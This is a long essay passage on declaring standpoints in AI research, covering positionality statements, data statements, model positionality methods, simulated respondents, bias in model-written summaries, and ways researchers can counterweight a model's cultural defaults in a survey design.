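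Declining makes sense when a user demands a verdict the model has no basis for, such as which of two nationalities deserves to live. In other cases, it can favor whoever already has more power. If the woman with the job offer has to reply by Friday and the assistant won't discuss it, her husband's objection stands. Kirk and colleagues also found that refusals substantially lowered users' ratings of a reply, and by more than phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" did.

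Many tasks force a model to pick one answer. In a bedtime story about a girl who disobeys her grandmother, the girl might come to harm or find treasure, and the model has to choose an ending. When it translates a letter into a language with formal and informal pronouns, it has to choose between them. A model that sorts a thousand job applications or answers a company's emails overnight can't stop at every contested value, and the people it affects may never learn that there was a choice. In these cases, the most a developer can do is choose the default openly and make it easy to change.

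## What does declaring a standpoint achieve?

A developer who wants to choose a default openly has to say who chose it and on what assumptions. Social scientists already use positionality statements for this, and some researchers want to attach similar statements to datasets and models.

The practice of declaring a standpoint grew out of feminist standpoint theory and Harding's idea of strong objectivity. In a positionality statement, authors describe where they stand in relation to their subject, the people they study and the setting of the work. Many social science journals now ask for one, according to de Sousa, de Souza Santos and Gama (2024), in *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research*. They searched 131 studies of diversity in software engineering, published up to May 2020, and found only one with an explicit statement.

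Other parts of computing have moved faster. In 2024 the chairs of FAccT, the conference on fairness in AI, recommended that authors include statements of their standpoint, and many more authors did, as Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025) report in *Disclosure without Engagement*. RESPECT, a conference on equity in computing, requires them. The reason Medina-Kim gives in *RESPECT AI Statement* is that all knowledge is socially situated.

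### What a useful statement contains

A useful statement gives the authors' position, a decision it may have affected, and what they did about it. Many give only the position. *WEIRD FAccTs* says that its authors are men from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy who work as researchers in the United Kingdom, and lists their fields, from privacy to urbanism. It doesn't connect any of this to a decision in the study. The authors took their method from an earlier study, so there may have been few decisions for their backgrounds to affect, but readers have to guess.

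De Sousa and colleagues found a few better examples. One team studied how people perceive the performance of men and women in software engineering. Its members acknowledged that their interpretation of the responses might have been biased, and explained that several of them had evaluated the data and that the team consisted of two women and two men. Another team, of Black men and women, interviewed Black women in computing and deliberately kept accounts that differed from their own experience. Readers can check the results for such accounts. Boyd (2025), in *QUINTA*, a framework for examining one's own part in data science, connects her position to the scope of her work. She is based in the United States and limits her case study mainly to the American #MeToo movement.

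Suppose a team compares how well two AI assistants handle family quarrels. It could write, "We are three men and a woman who studied computer science in the United States." Or it could write, "We all left home at eighteen, and our first scoring guide gave a point for encouraging independence. Two colleagues in Yogyakarta objected. We removed the point and scored the answers again, and the assistant that had scored lower came out ahead." The second statement gives fewer facts about the team, but it lets a critic ask for both scoring guides and repeat the comparison.

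### A Western account of value alignment

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on making AI systems act in line with human values. They collected 172 papers and analysed 85 in full, labelling passages by subject and grouping the labels into six themes. They used these themes to define value alignment as a continuing process between people and machines.

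In their limitations section, they write that they read only papers in English and that the research they analysed neglected non-Western ethical systems. They add that being a Western team would have increased the influence of Western values on their interpretation, and conclude that the paper presents "a dominantly Western perspective".

This is more useful than a list of nationalities because it warns readers that a Confucian or Islamic account may exist even though the review includes none. But McKinlay and colleagues leave the remedy to others, recommending only that future studies look at non-Western approaches. They also don't say which of their six themes another team might have drawn differently.

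The declaration may even draw attention to the wrong decision. The reviewers dropped 13 papers because they weren't available in English. Adding them to the 172 would have made them 7 percent of the total, and they could have been translated. The choice of database and search terms probably mattered more. A scholar in Jakarta or Cairo may discuss the same problem without calling it "value alignment", or may publish in a journal that the database doesn't cover.

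One person also did all the coding, so that person's assumptions affected every label. McKinlay and colleagues report the single coder in their methods section but don't connect this with the team's standpoint. They did promise to publish their data. A team elsewhere could then code the same papers and find out how much the result depends on who reads them, which no declaration can establish.

### Objections to positionality statements

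Critics worry that readers may treat a statement as a credential. An author who belongs to the group she studies may gain more authority than her evidence justifies, and one who confesses his privilege may gain credit for candour. Boyd lists narcissism, self-righteousness and excessive confession among the known dangers of writing about oneself in research, and repeats the advice that authors should explain why they are doing it. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) replies that statements exist to give readers context and confer no legitimacy. *Exploring Positionality in HCI* (2025), a study of research on human-computer interaction, likewise defends them as potentially valuable but not as markers of rigour. These replies make clear what authors should intend, but authors can't control how readers will take a statement, so the best protection is still Wylie's rule of judging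 a claim by how well it fits the evidence.

Disclosure can also hurt the person who makes it. Mark Fathi Massoud, a scholar of law and society, argued in *The Price of Positionality* (2022) that disclosure burdens scholars from marginalised groups more than others. A reviewer may discount a Muslim woman's study of Islamic law as advocacy and never ask how a Christian man's background shaped his. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* suggests that authors need not list their identities, because their political beliefs or training may be more informative.

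If disclosure is voluntary, however, those who disclose may stand out. *Exploring Positionality in HCI* found that statements are often confined to sensitive subjects. A researcher who studies racism then declares a position while one who designs a rating form doesn't, which wrongly implies that only the first has one. Wonkhe's *Positionality statements are relevant for all research* argues for extending the practice to every field, including quantitative work. A general rule would remove the contrast, but it also produces statements from people who have nothing they want to say. Schroeder and colleagues analysed every statement at FAccT from 2018 to 2024 and found thoughtful ones, but also many authors who disclosed identities without discussing any effect on the research. A journal could avoid much of this by requiring researchers to explain their contestable decisions and making disclosure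 of identity optional.

Schroeder and colleagues worry that if an author writes only that she is an Indian woman, readers may fall back on stereotypes to guess what she thinks. Describing a decision leaves them less to guess and may bring in facts that matter more than nationality or gender. The FAccT paper does not discuss how working for a technology company might affect the research. This is a serious omission for AI, because models from different American companies differ in their politics even though the companies' engineers probably have similar backgrounds.

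The most damaging criticism is that researchers can declare a standpoint instead of changing their method. Schroeder and colleagues found authors who used their identity to excuse methodological choices. The statement "We are English speakers", for example, can obscure the fact that the authors didn't hire a translator. In *Positionality and Its Problems* (2023), Savolainen and colleagues go further and argue that researchers can't write credible statements about their own position, because that position limits what they can see of it.

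This is partly right. A team whose members all left home at eighteen may never think to mention it, for the same reason that Harding thought a community can't find its shared values by repeating its own experiments. But the team can report that colleagues in Yogyakarta objected and that it changed the scoring guide, even without complete self-knowledge. The argument is therefore a reason to work out a position from what people do rather than rely on introspection.

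### Declarations attached to datasets and models

The oldest declarations for AI systems record how a dataset was made. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed *data statements*, in which the makers of a language dataset describe why they selected the texts, which variety of a language the texts are in, and who wrote and labelled them. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets* the same year, in which the makers of any dataset answer a longer list of questions, including what it is for and how they collected it. Such a record would let an Indonesian developer see that nobody from Indonesia had labelled the data. But it mainly covers what the makers intended and did. The makers of the C4 corpus could have described their filter honestly without knowing that it removed African-American English.

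Cambo (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, summarises work with Darren Gergle that starts from people's judgements instead. They define *model positionality* as a model's social position relative to the setting where people develop and use it, and they hold that it can differ from its builder's. To study it, they record which items each rater labelled and how, and call this record the rater's "fingerprint". A model that labels the same items gets one too. A data scientist can then measure how similar any two fingerprints are and group raters who judge alike, a step that Cambo calls position mining. They demonstrated the method on a well-known set of Wikipedia comments that more than 3,000 raters had labelled as toxic or not.

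The benefit is that a developer can ask for whom a model is accurate. Suppose that 80 percent of raters belong to one group and 20 percent to another, and that the model agrees with the first group on 95 percent of comments and with the second on 60 percent. Then

average agreement = 0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 60 = 88 percent

A report of 88 percent accuracy would hide the model's disagreement with one group on two comments in five. Raters don't have to disclose an identity for this method to work, which avoids the exposure that worries Massoud. But a group of similar fingerprints has no name, so the developer learns that some people disagree with the model, not who they are or why.

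For *NLPositionality* (2023), Sebastin Santy and colleagues had 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries label 600 items from existing datasets for either social acceptability or hate speech. They calculated how closely each demographic group's answers matched the original labels and the outputs of several models. Both matched the answers of Western, white, college-educated and younger people most closely, and those of non-binary people and people whose first language isn't English least closely.

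A dataset's position in this sense describes whose judgements its labels resemble, and these needn't be the judgements of the people who made it. If raters in Nairobi follow instructions from California, their labels may resemble Californian judgements. The method is therefore a useful check on a data statement, which might truthfully record that all the raters were Kenyan without revealing this resemblance. Its weakness is that it relies on volunteers, and people who take online tests out of interest may differ from their neighbours.

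Neither method reveals a rater's reasons. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to reflect on how their own position influenced their judgements while they labelled material for aligning a language model, a practice the researchers call *reflexive annotating*. They interviewed five of the workers afterwards. The workers considered how several parts of their identity acted together, which a form with boxes for age and gender would not capture, and some acknowledged the limits of their own view. A rater who marks down an answer about a father and son could record that she was following the client's instructions and that her own family would have preferred the answer.

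Reflexive annotating nudged workers towards changing their viewpoint, so a developer who uses it learns what people think after reflection, which may differ from what they would have said at first. Some workers also found it emotionally exposing, and a paid rater may offer whatever reflection the client seems to want. A study of 30 people can show that raters are able to give such reasons, but not that a model trained with them would treat anyone better.

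The most ambitious proposal is aimed at users. Conti and Seele (2025) want programmers to state their assumptions and political biases, so that a company can issue an AI positionality statement describing the "residual and inherited biases" in its system. Murray-Rust and colleagues note that the proposal focuses on biases that creators can recognise in themselves or derive systematically from the system. A programmer who builds a legal adviser on someone else's model can describe her own assumptions but knows little about that model's raters. Murray-Rust and colleagues find that companies offering such products seldom publish anything about the combined effect of all the earlier choices.

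| Declaration | Who declares | What others can check | What a critic can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement or datasheet | The dataset's makers | Whether the record fits the data | The choice of texts, languages and raters |
| Model positionality, by fingerprints | Nobody; a data scientist compares labels | Which raters the model agrees with | Whose labels the developer treats as correct |
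| *NLPositionality* | Nobody; outside researchers infer it | How well each group's answers match the labels | Using the data for people whose judgements it doesn't match |
| Reflexive annotating | The raters | Whether the reason supports the label | A single label and the reason for it |
| AI positionality statement | The programmers, through the company | Whether the system behaves as described | The defaults that the company admits to |

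A company that published such a statement would give its critics something specific to dispute. If it acknowledged that its assistant puts an adult's own wishes first, the friend in Indonesia could object to the policy, and the company couldn't dismiss his case as an isolated error. But companies can also use statements as credentials. Murray-Rust and colleagues ask whether they have taken an idea made by and for marginalised people and applied it to corporate machinery. They answer that they use it to question the excessive trust people place in models. A company that writes its own statement has the opposite interest, because it profits from that trust. A statement also doesn't change who takes part in building the system. *The violence of the majority* argues that recognising positionality in AI ethics requires including underrepresented perspectives at every stage from data collection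 to deployment.

### What users do with a declaration

Telling users what values a model has could help them allow for those values. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested whether such a declaration changes how people write. They recruited 149 people online, 76 in the United States and 73 in India. Each person wrote two short pieces in English. One was about a favourite food or festival, and the other was either about a favourite public figure or a request to a boss for leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

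Some participants saw a bar chart of "the AI's values" before writing, but not while writing. It showed values such as its ratings of the importance of family, work and religion. The researchers got these values by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, each at least ten times. They measured reliance as the share of characters in the finished piece that came from the AI's suggestions. They also scored how similar people's pieces on the same topic were, with higher scores meaning more similar.

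| What people did before writing | People | Reliance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the values survey themselves | 40 | 36.4% | 0.531 |
| Saw the AI's values | 39 | 23.8% | 0.462 |
| Answered the survey, then saw the AI's values | 34 | 29.7% | 0.581 |
| Answered the survey, then saw their answers beside the AI's | 36 | 32.2% | 0.596 |

Gao and colleagues report that seeing the AI's values reduced reliance by about 20 percent on average, and by about a third among people who saw only the AI's values. Indians relied on the AI more than Americans did, but reliance fell in both countries, from 51 to 36 percent in India and from 22 to 11 percent in the United States.

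The evidence for an effect is weaker than it appears from these figures. Only the group that saw the AI's values without answering the survey first differed significantly from the comparison group, and a test of all four groups together found no significant difference (p = 0.127). The comparison group had answered the survey before writing, so the two groups differed in more than whether they saw the chart. When both groups had answered the survey first, the fall was from 36.4 to 29.7 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

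The main test also seems to count each piece of writing separately, since its degrees of freedom match the number of pieces and not the number of people. If *r* is the correlation between a person's reliance in one piece and in the other, a rough correction is

corrected test statistic = 2.54 / √(1 + *r*)

The result has to exceed about 2.17 to pass the study's threshold, so it fails if *r* is above roughly 0.37. People who accept suggestions in one piece may well accept them in the next.

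The results for originality were mixed. People who saw only the AI's values wrote pieces that were less alike than the comparison group's, but the other two groups wrote pieces that were more alike. Showing people how their values differ from a model's may therefore not increase originality, and may even reduce it. Gao and colleagues suggest that the comparison made the AI seem more like a person, or that a bar chart made people's values look too simple to take seriously.

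The experiment also did not measure accuracy. A question about someone's favourite food has no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether participants rejected the suggestions that misrepresented them and kept the good ones. Relying less on suggestions helps only if people reject the bad ones, and someone writing in a second language may lose useful help.

The experiment also can't show whether the chart has to be accurate to make people more cautious. No group saw a false chart or a general warning about bias, and either might have worked just as well. People whose social values differed more from those on the chart relied on the AI less, which suggests that they may have paid attention to what it showed. But the researchers examined this only among people who had seen the AI's values, so the same people might have relied on it less even without seeing them.

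### Can a model declare its own position?

The chart was in effect a self-description, because it consisted of GPT-4o's answers to questions about itself. One answer was that it attends religious services once a year. GPT-4o can't attend services, so this is more likely an estimate of what a typical person would say.

Gao and colleagues also compared the stated values with the 21,557 suggestions that participants saw. Most suggestions were neutral. GPT-4o had answered that religion was not very important, but 0.90 percent of its suggestions supported that statement and 0.71 percent contradicted it. It had also answered that politics was not important at all, and more suggestions contradicted this than supported it. The tasks gave little reason to mention politics, and GPT-4o classified the suggestions itself, with which a human check agreed only moderately. Still, someone who had read only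 the chart could have predicted very little about the suggestions.

A model's account of its own standpoint may not be accurate, because the same training text, raters and system prompt that influence its advice also influence that account. If a company trains its model to call itself neutral, the model will do so whatever its defaults are. If the training text contains many articles about Western bias in AI, the model may report a Western bias because it has learned to repeat what people write about models. Either answer can also change with the wording or language of the question.

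A person's account of herself may be wrong too, but other people can question her about it and hold her to it later. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that owning a position is a risk because it leaves the owner open to challenge. That risk doesn't apply to a model. Its output can describe it as Western in one conversation and impartial in the next, and nobody's reputation depends on which description it gives unless the company adopts the claim as its own.

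An assistant's description of its own values can still suggest what to test. If the description includes giving weight to family obligations, a researcher can write a hundred prompts in Indonesian about family quarrels, leave out any mention of culture, and count how often the advice begins with what the relatives need. The count would be equally good evidence of the assistant's default behavior if nobody had asked it to describe itself.

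## How can researchers counterweight the standpoint of the AI they work with?

A researcher who shares an assistant's leanings may miss its influence, even if she knows what those leanings are. If three philosophers, all Western men, ask a model to draft questions for a global survey on what AI should value, the draft will probably look sensible to them. Their approval is weak evidence that the questions are good, because the model learned from many authors with educations like theirs.

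Researchers can *counterweight* the AI's standpoint by changing who answers, which questions they ask or how they combine the answers, so that the result doesn't depend on one standpoint. Sometimes this takes only a different prompt, but it can also mean involving different people.

### How two standpoints reinforce each other

A model can help with every stage of the philosophers' project. The table gives a plausible guess at what each side would contribute.

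| Stage | What the philosophers bring | What the model may add | What may go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | "Which principles should AI follow?" | Autonomy, fairness, transparency | Whether an AI should advise families at all |
| Finding literature | Journals they already read | Famous papers in English | Work in Indonesian or Arabic, oral teaching |
| Drafting items | Abstract statements to agree with | More statements in the same style | Situations in which people ask for help |
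| Simulating respondents | Rough ideas about other countries | Typical answers with little variation | People who disagree with their own group |
| Coding interviews | Categories from moral theory | Themes that speakers state openly | Meanings that a local listener would infer |
| Summarising | An interest in principles | Tidy, positive conclusions | Grief, anger and awkward detail |

Small skews at each stage can compound into a large one. Suppose each stage keeps all the material that starts from the individual but only 80 percent of the material that starts from the family. After six stages, about 26 percent (0.8⁶) of the family material remains.

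The evidence on the early stages is fairly indirect. Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that when language models suggested references for published papers, the suggestions were skewed towards highly cited work even more than the papers' own references. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that writers who used AI produced stories that were about 8 percent more novel, but also more like one another. If the same is true of research questions, each philosopher could get a better question from the model while the field as a whole explores a narrower range of questions.

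### Simulated respondents

Surveying people in many countries is expensive, so the philosophers may be tempted to use *simulated respondents*, model answers that stand in for people's. *Computational KJ-Hō* (Ban, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. It cites market research by Brand and colleagues in which models' estimates of what shoppers would pay matched human data with 64 to 90 percent accuracy.

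But a model can get an average about right and still be wrong about which groups hold which opinions. Ban also cites Bisbee and colleagues, who examined regression coefficients, which describe how traits such as age or party relate to an opinion. In simulated data, 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and 32 percent of those had the opposite sign, so about 15 percent of all the relationships were reversed.

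Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether models told to speak as members of a group answer more like those members or like outsiders imagining them. They recruited 3,200 Americans, some of whom answered questions as themselves while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then told four models, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of 16 identities, such as a woman or a person with impaired vision, and compared 100 answers for each with the two sets of human answers.

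One question was what it is like to have the identity in America today. The researchers applied six similarity measures to each of the four models, giving 24 comparisons per identity. The answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' version in 18 comparisons for a person with impaired vision, 16 for a non-binary person and 23 for a white person. The comparisons reuse the same answers, so they aren't independent evidence, but their direction is fairly consistent. Asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person might well imagine this answer, on the assumption that a blind person's politics are about blindness.

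Wang and colleagues think this happens because online text seldom records who wrote it. Text containing the words "a blind person" may easily come from someone who can see. White people rarely mention being white, so much of the text that mentions it comes from other people. The problem didn't appear when the models judged whether comments were toxic, where assigning an identity barely changed the answers.

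The simulated groups' answers also varied less than those of the real groups on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the replies onto five-point scales, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five points. Wang and colleagues call this *flattening*, which they blame on training that rewards the most likely continuation. This is a serious fault in a survey about contested values, because a woman who disagrees with her neighbours is one of the people the philosophers most need to hear from.

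These were models from 2023, and the people were all American. Newer models may do better, although Wang and colleagues expect both problems to last as long as developers train on ordinary web text in the usual way. Researchers are most tempted to simulate people they have little data on, and those simulations are the hardest to check. The philosophers could compare simulated Americans with plenty of real data, but they had no data on Hadza foragers.

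M. J. Crockett and Lisa Messeri (2025) describe the resulting danger in *AI Surrogates and illusions of generalizability in cognitive science*. A study with simulated participants from 40 countries appears to cover more of humanity than one with 200 students, and the researchers who run it may come to believe that it does. Crockett and Messeri are predicting how researchers will behave, not reporting an experiment, but their argument is easy to believe because psychologists generalised from American undergraduates for decades. Simulated participants are an even weaker basis for generalising because they aren't people.

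Simulated respondents are still useful for testing a questionnaire before real people answer it. They can reveal that a question is ambiguous or that an answer option is missing, and the philosophers can then discard the answers. This doesn't require simulating nationalities or races. Wang and colleagues got at least as wide a range of replies by giving GPT-4 random hobbies and pets as by giving it demographic labels.

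### What a summary does to a life story

Even when researchers collect answers from real people, a model's standpoint remains a problem if the model interprets those answers. For *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), Subbiah, Mian and colleagues worked with psychologists on 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans told their life stories chapter by chapter. The interviews were private, so the researchers couldn't send them to a commercial model. Instead, three small open models, two from Meta and one from Alibaba, wrote five summaries of each interview, along with a list of the person's core values.

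Some of the errors were severe. One man recounted early success at school before he slid into an addiction connected with his family, but a summary described his whole life as having revolved around addiction. Another summary attributed a "hatred for white people" to a Black interviewee who had grown up with little positive contact with white people. Others left out a brother's death and a woman's account of childhood sexual abuse.

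Subbiah and colleagues measured how each summary changed the wording and emotional tone of the original interview, and whether the change differed between groups. Relative to other groups, all three models made Black men sound warmer than they had in their own words, while white men's summaries gained the most in competence. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt giving the person's race and gender. Since the interview stayed the same, any systematic change in the listed values had to come from the model. With the added sentence, all three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men.

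That last result deserves the most weight. The researchers report changes in the top 20 values for four groups and three models. That makes 240 comparisons, of which about 12 would pass a 5 percent significance test by chance. A shift that appears in all three models is harder to dismiss. The measures of meaning are less certain because they rely on another language model, which may also handle African-American English poorly.

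Three psychology students also read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. They found racial stereotypes in 8 to 21 percent of the summaries of Black interviewees, depending on the model, and in none of the summaries of white interviewees. They found gender stereotypes more often for men than for women, which someone checking only for bias against women would have missed. But each of these figures is based on interviews with only four people. The study also doesn't show whether human summarisers would have done better, and Subbiah and colleagues say that many of the shifts were small enough for some models to remain usable.

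They suggest that researchers run the same tests on their own data and publish the result as a *positionality portrait* of the model. The philosophers would check whether the model changes replies from Nigeria more than replies from Norway before letting it summarise either.

### Is it enough to know about the bias?

In a paper for the 2026 language-resources conference LREC, Smith and colleagues argue that researchers should examine their tools as critically as their sources and their own position. Citing Murray-Rust and colleagues, they point out that people tend to trust a machine's output as objective even while they converse with a language model as if it were human. They conclude that people can use biased tools if they know about the biases and allow for them.

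Adjusting for a known bias works less well with a model than with a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high, because the model's errors change with the group, the language and the wording of the prompt. A researcher who has read that models are "Western" knows roughly which way to adjust but not how far. In the life stories, the needed correction differed between Black men and white women, so knowing about the bias is a good reason to test the model on the material at hand but can't replace that test.

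### Cultural prompting and personas

The easiest remedy is *cultural prompting*, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or culture would. Tao and colleagues tried it in the study that placed five OpenAI models on a map of the world's values. With GPT-4 and its two successors, cultural prompting moved the model's answers closer to those of local people for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories. For the rest, it didn't help or made the match worse.

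This is an improvement, but on an easy task, since the models may have seen the survey's results in training. Interpretation is harder. Causal Map's *What’s your positionality, robot* (2025), a blog post from a company that analyses interviews, describes a study by Wei and colleagues in which GPT labelled passages by theme. The results stayed skewed towards WEIRD cultures even after the researchers translated the prompt and added a sentence about cultural background. The post also mentions research by Sakaguchi and colleagues on Japanese clinical interviews, where ChatGPT found the explicit themes quite well but missed the implicit, culture-specific ones.

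Causal Map fairly objects that one sentence describes a background very thinly. It suggests giving two models different, fuller positions and comparing the results. Wang and colleagues found that names such as "Darnell Pierre" produced answers closer to Black Americans' own than the label "Black man" did. This is probably because authors' names appear beside what they wrote. The effect was partial, and it was less clear for white men and women. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes output more random, didn't fix flattening. GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

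Suppose the philosophers create 20 personas, from a Kenyan farmer to a Korean monk, and all 20 approve of a question. It would be natural to feel reassured, but all the personas depend on the same training text and the same later training. If the model has learned an outsider's idea of farmers, no persona can correct it, because none has met a farmer. A standard formula shows how much the shared source matters. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of *n* witnesses, then

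effective number of independent witnesses = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Twenty personas whose errors correlate at 0.5 would count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent opinions. A thousand would still count as fewer than two. Three people with very different lives, whose errors correlate at only 0.1, would count as 2.5. These correlations are invented. If a mistake comes straight from the training text, the personas could count as close to one opinion.

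Models from different countries should have biases that are less correlated, but perhaps only slightly, because developers train on overlapping web text and some build on one another's models. Alibaba's model, like Meta's, reduced personal growth in its portrayals of Black men. Chinese and American models do differ over political figures, so comparing them can quickly and cheaply reveal that a question is contested, though agreement between them proves little.

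### Bringing in other people

Writing a survey in several languages changes what respondents see, and the language also affects how models answer. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) used models to simulate surveys from Egypt and the United States, and the answers matched each population better when the prompt was in its main language. The match was worst for underrepresented groups and culturally sensitive topics, where researchers would most need a close match.

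Survey researchers often check a translation by having someone else translate it back. This catches blunders but can miss a change of meaning. If a translator renders *malu* as "embarrassment", a second translator may turn "embarrassment" back into *malu*, and the item passes even though the English version has lost its social meaning. It is safer to write some items in Indonesian first and translate those into English, so that Indonesian speakers don't always get the awkward version. The philosophers can also ask a few people in each country to explain each question in their own words.

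Researchers would do even better with *co-analysts*, colleagues from other social positions who share in the work. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) proposes that language communities act as co-designers and co-auditors of speech technology, with real influence over how developers evaluate it, where they deploy it and how they repair harm. The same principle suits surveys. A consultant who sees 40 finished items can improve their phrasing, but she can't easily say that the whole survey is about the wrong thing. To change its subject, she needs to join before it is written, and she needs pay, authorship and the right to remove items.

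Good evidence shows that the choice of analyst matters. Ban cites a project by Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues in which several analysts reworked the data from each of 100 studies, and complete agreement with the original papers was only 34 percent. Ban concludes that adding analysts tends to add bias. One could equally conclude that a single analysis hides how much the result depends on the analyst, and that researchers should present several analyses side by side.

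Software can help with this. *Reflexis* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a workspace that asks analysts to state their position, records how their categories change, and turns disagreements into topics for discussion. In a trial with six pairs of qualitative researchers, it encouraged more detailed reflection and more productive conversations. But twelve people's experience can't show that the findings were better, and if both researchers in a pair share an assumption, the software will have no disagreement to show them.

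Researchers can also ask participants to check their findings. The man whose life had supposedly revolved around addiction could have quickly corrected that claim. But participants may agree out of politeness, or object to a conclusion that is unflattering but true. David Thomas (2017) reviewed the practice and found little evidence that it improves findings in general. It is probably more useful for checking specific claims about a person's own words than for checking abstract themes.

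*Oversampling* means recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population would give, so that researchers can report the group's answers separately. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 respondents from a minority, and about 5 with 400. The larger sample avoids some of the problems of weighting up a handful of answers afterwards. It makes estimates more precise but doesn't correct errors caused by a bad question.

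Finally, researchers can state the limits of their results. Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay (2017) proposed in *Constraints on Generality* that every empirical paper name the population it applies to and explain why the researchers expect the result to hold there. A good constraint is a prediction that others can test, such as "We expect a different answer from people who have never used a chatbot." It stops readers from assuming that a result from Oxford also holds in Kano, though it does not offset any bias in the data.

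### Does Computational KJ-Hō remove a standpoint?

All of this takes time, and Ban proposes a way to draw the groupings from the data. The Japanese anthropologist Jiro Kawakita developed the KJ method, or *KJ-hō*, in the 1960s for teams with piles of field notes. The team members write each observation on a card, group the cards that feel close, give every group a heading, arrange the groups to show how they relate, and then agree on a written account. They try not to start from a theory. The method is limited to one or two hundred cards because nobody can take in many more at once.

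Ban wants a specialised language model to do the grouping for far larger collections of interviews. Developers would first train it further on marketing research, business news and Japanese company histories, including those of bankrupt firms. They would then show it examples of experts drawing insights from consumers' words. Human analysts would set the goal and judge the results but leave the grouping to the model, an approach Ban calls "analyst-bias-free".

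Ban's claim is narrower than the phrase suggests. Ban accepts that every trained model inherits premises and wants to exclude only the expectations an analyst brings to a particular project, such as a hunch that a new drink will appeal to young women. If experts choose the training examples, their biases would seem to get back into the model. Ban replies that the model should learn the experts' domain knowledge, for instance that "high price" is usually a complaint and "premium" a compliment, and that several experts would review each example to reduce the influence of any one expert's quirks.

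That distinction is useful, but much of a standpoint counts as domain knowledge. A marketing researcher has learned to see people as consumers. If a widow says she pours her late husband a cup of sake every evening, the system may well classify this as a drinking occasion. Harding's point about shared values applies here, since reviewers from the same profession would probably approve. One of Ban's proposed tests, whether several models trained on the same text agree, has the same weakness. A better one has judges compare the system's results with those of human teams without knowing which is which. This could expose the profession's assumptions if some of the teams came from outside marketing.

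The proposal therefore replaces one analyst's standpoint with that of experienced Japanese marketing researchers. For a firm in Osaka, this could be a clear improvement on a general model and a hurried analyst. It also gives a Japanese method a central role in a field that mostly uses Western ones, though Ban acknowledges that "non-Western" is not the same as Japanese.

Nobody can yet say how well it works, because Ban's paper presents a design, not a finished system. In a preliminary study, general models labelled 779 sake reviews. Agreement with human labels was 0.091 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.317 for GPT-4o mini. Ban sees these low scores as a reason for specialised training. But both models are old, and the score more than tripled between them, so newer general models may have closed part of the gap without such training.

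### Should some researchers refuse to use AI?

*We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (2025), by Tanisha Jowsey, Virginia Braun, Victoria Clarke and colleagues, has the support of more than 400 qualitative researchers. It rules out generative AI for reflexive analysis, in which the researcher's own history and reactions are part of the method and she keeps examining how they affect her reading. The paper argues that a model has no self to examine and can't make meaning, that this work should stay human, and that the technology harms both the environment and exploited workers.

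RESPECT, the equity conference, argues that no single language model can suit everyone. Sydney Corpus Lab's *Large language models (LLMs) in corpus linguistics* says the most ethical choice may be to use generative AI as little as possible or not at all, because older language tools use less energy and human analysts interpret well. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 12 researchers who use models as assistants. Participants described deliberately not engaging with the model as one response.

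Ahluwalia, Wilde and colleagues (2026), in *From bullshit to friction*, accept that models can't do reflexive analysis, but suggest using one as a devil's advocate whose strangeness may push a researcher to question her own assumptions. A pilot study that Ban cites gives this some support. GPT produced 54 initial codes from a set of interviews, including eight that the human analysts had not found.

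Ban also cites an evaluation of another AI analysis tool by 18 qualitative researchers, with contrasting results. Checking the tool's output tended to displace reflection, and novices trusted fluent output too much. The two findings are compatible if the order of work matters. A researcher who writes her own analysis first can treat the model's version as an objection to answer, but if she reads the model's version first, she may spend her effort correcting it.

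Refusing to use AI makes most sense where the researcher's reflection *is* the analysis. Reflexivity is a weaker reason to refuse when the task is finding every mention of religion in 10,000 short replies, though the objections about energy and labour still apply. Refusal also doesn't counterweight anything by itself, since the three philosophers would still be Western men if they worked without a model.

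### The three philosophers' survey

Suppose they decide to use a model, but carefully. They first find three co-analysts: a sociologist in Yogyakarta, a midwife in Kano and a community organiser in La Paz. Each writes her own items before seeing anyone else's, and so do the philosophers. Only then do they look at the model's draft. One of its items reads:

> AI systems should respect individuals' right to make their own decisions, even when their families disagree. (Strongly disagree to strongly agree)

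The philosophers like it. The sociologist points out that it mentions the family only as an obstacle, and that agreeing costs nothing because no other value is on offer. The midwife says that the women she works with would ask who is making the decision and about what. The organiser asks why the survey takes for granted that people want an AI's advice. They replace the item with this one:

> Sari is 24 and has a job offer in another city. Her grandmother is ill, and her parents want Sari to stay. She asks an AI assistant what to do. What should it do first?

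Respondents answer in their own words before they see any options. They then choose among helping Sari work out what she wants, asking what her grandmother and parents need, suggesting how the family could talk it over, reminding her of what her religion or community teaches, telling her to ask a person instead, and something else. Half the respondents read about a son instead of a daughter. The names change from country to country, and the team writes the Indonesian, Hausa and Spanish versions together with the English one.

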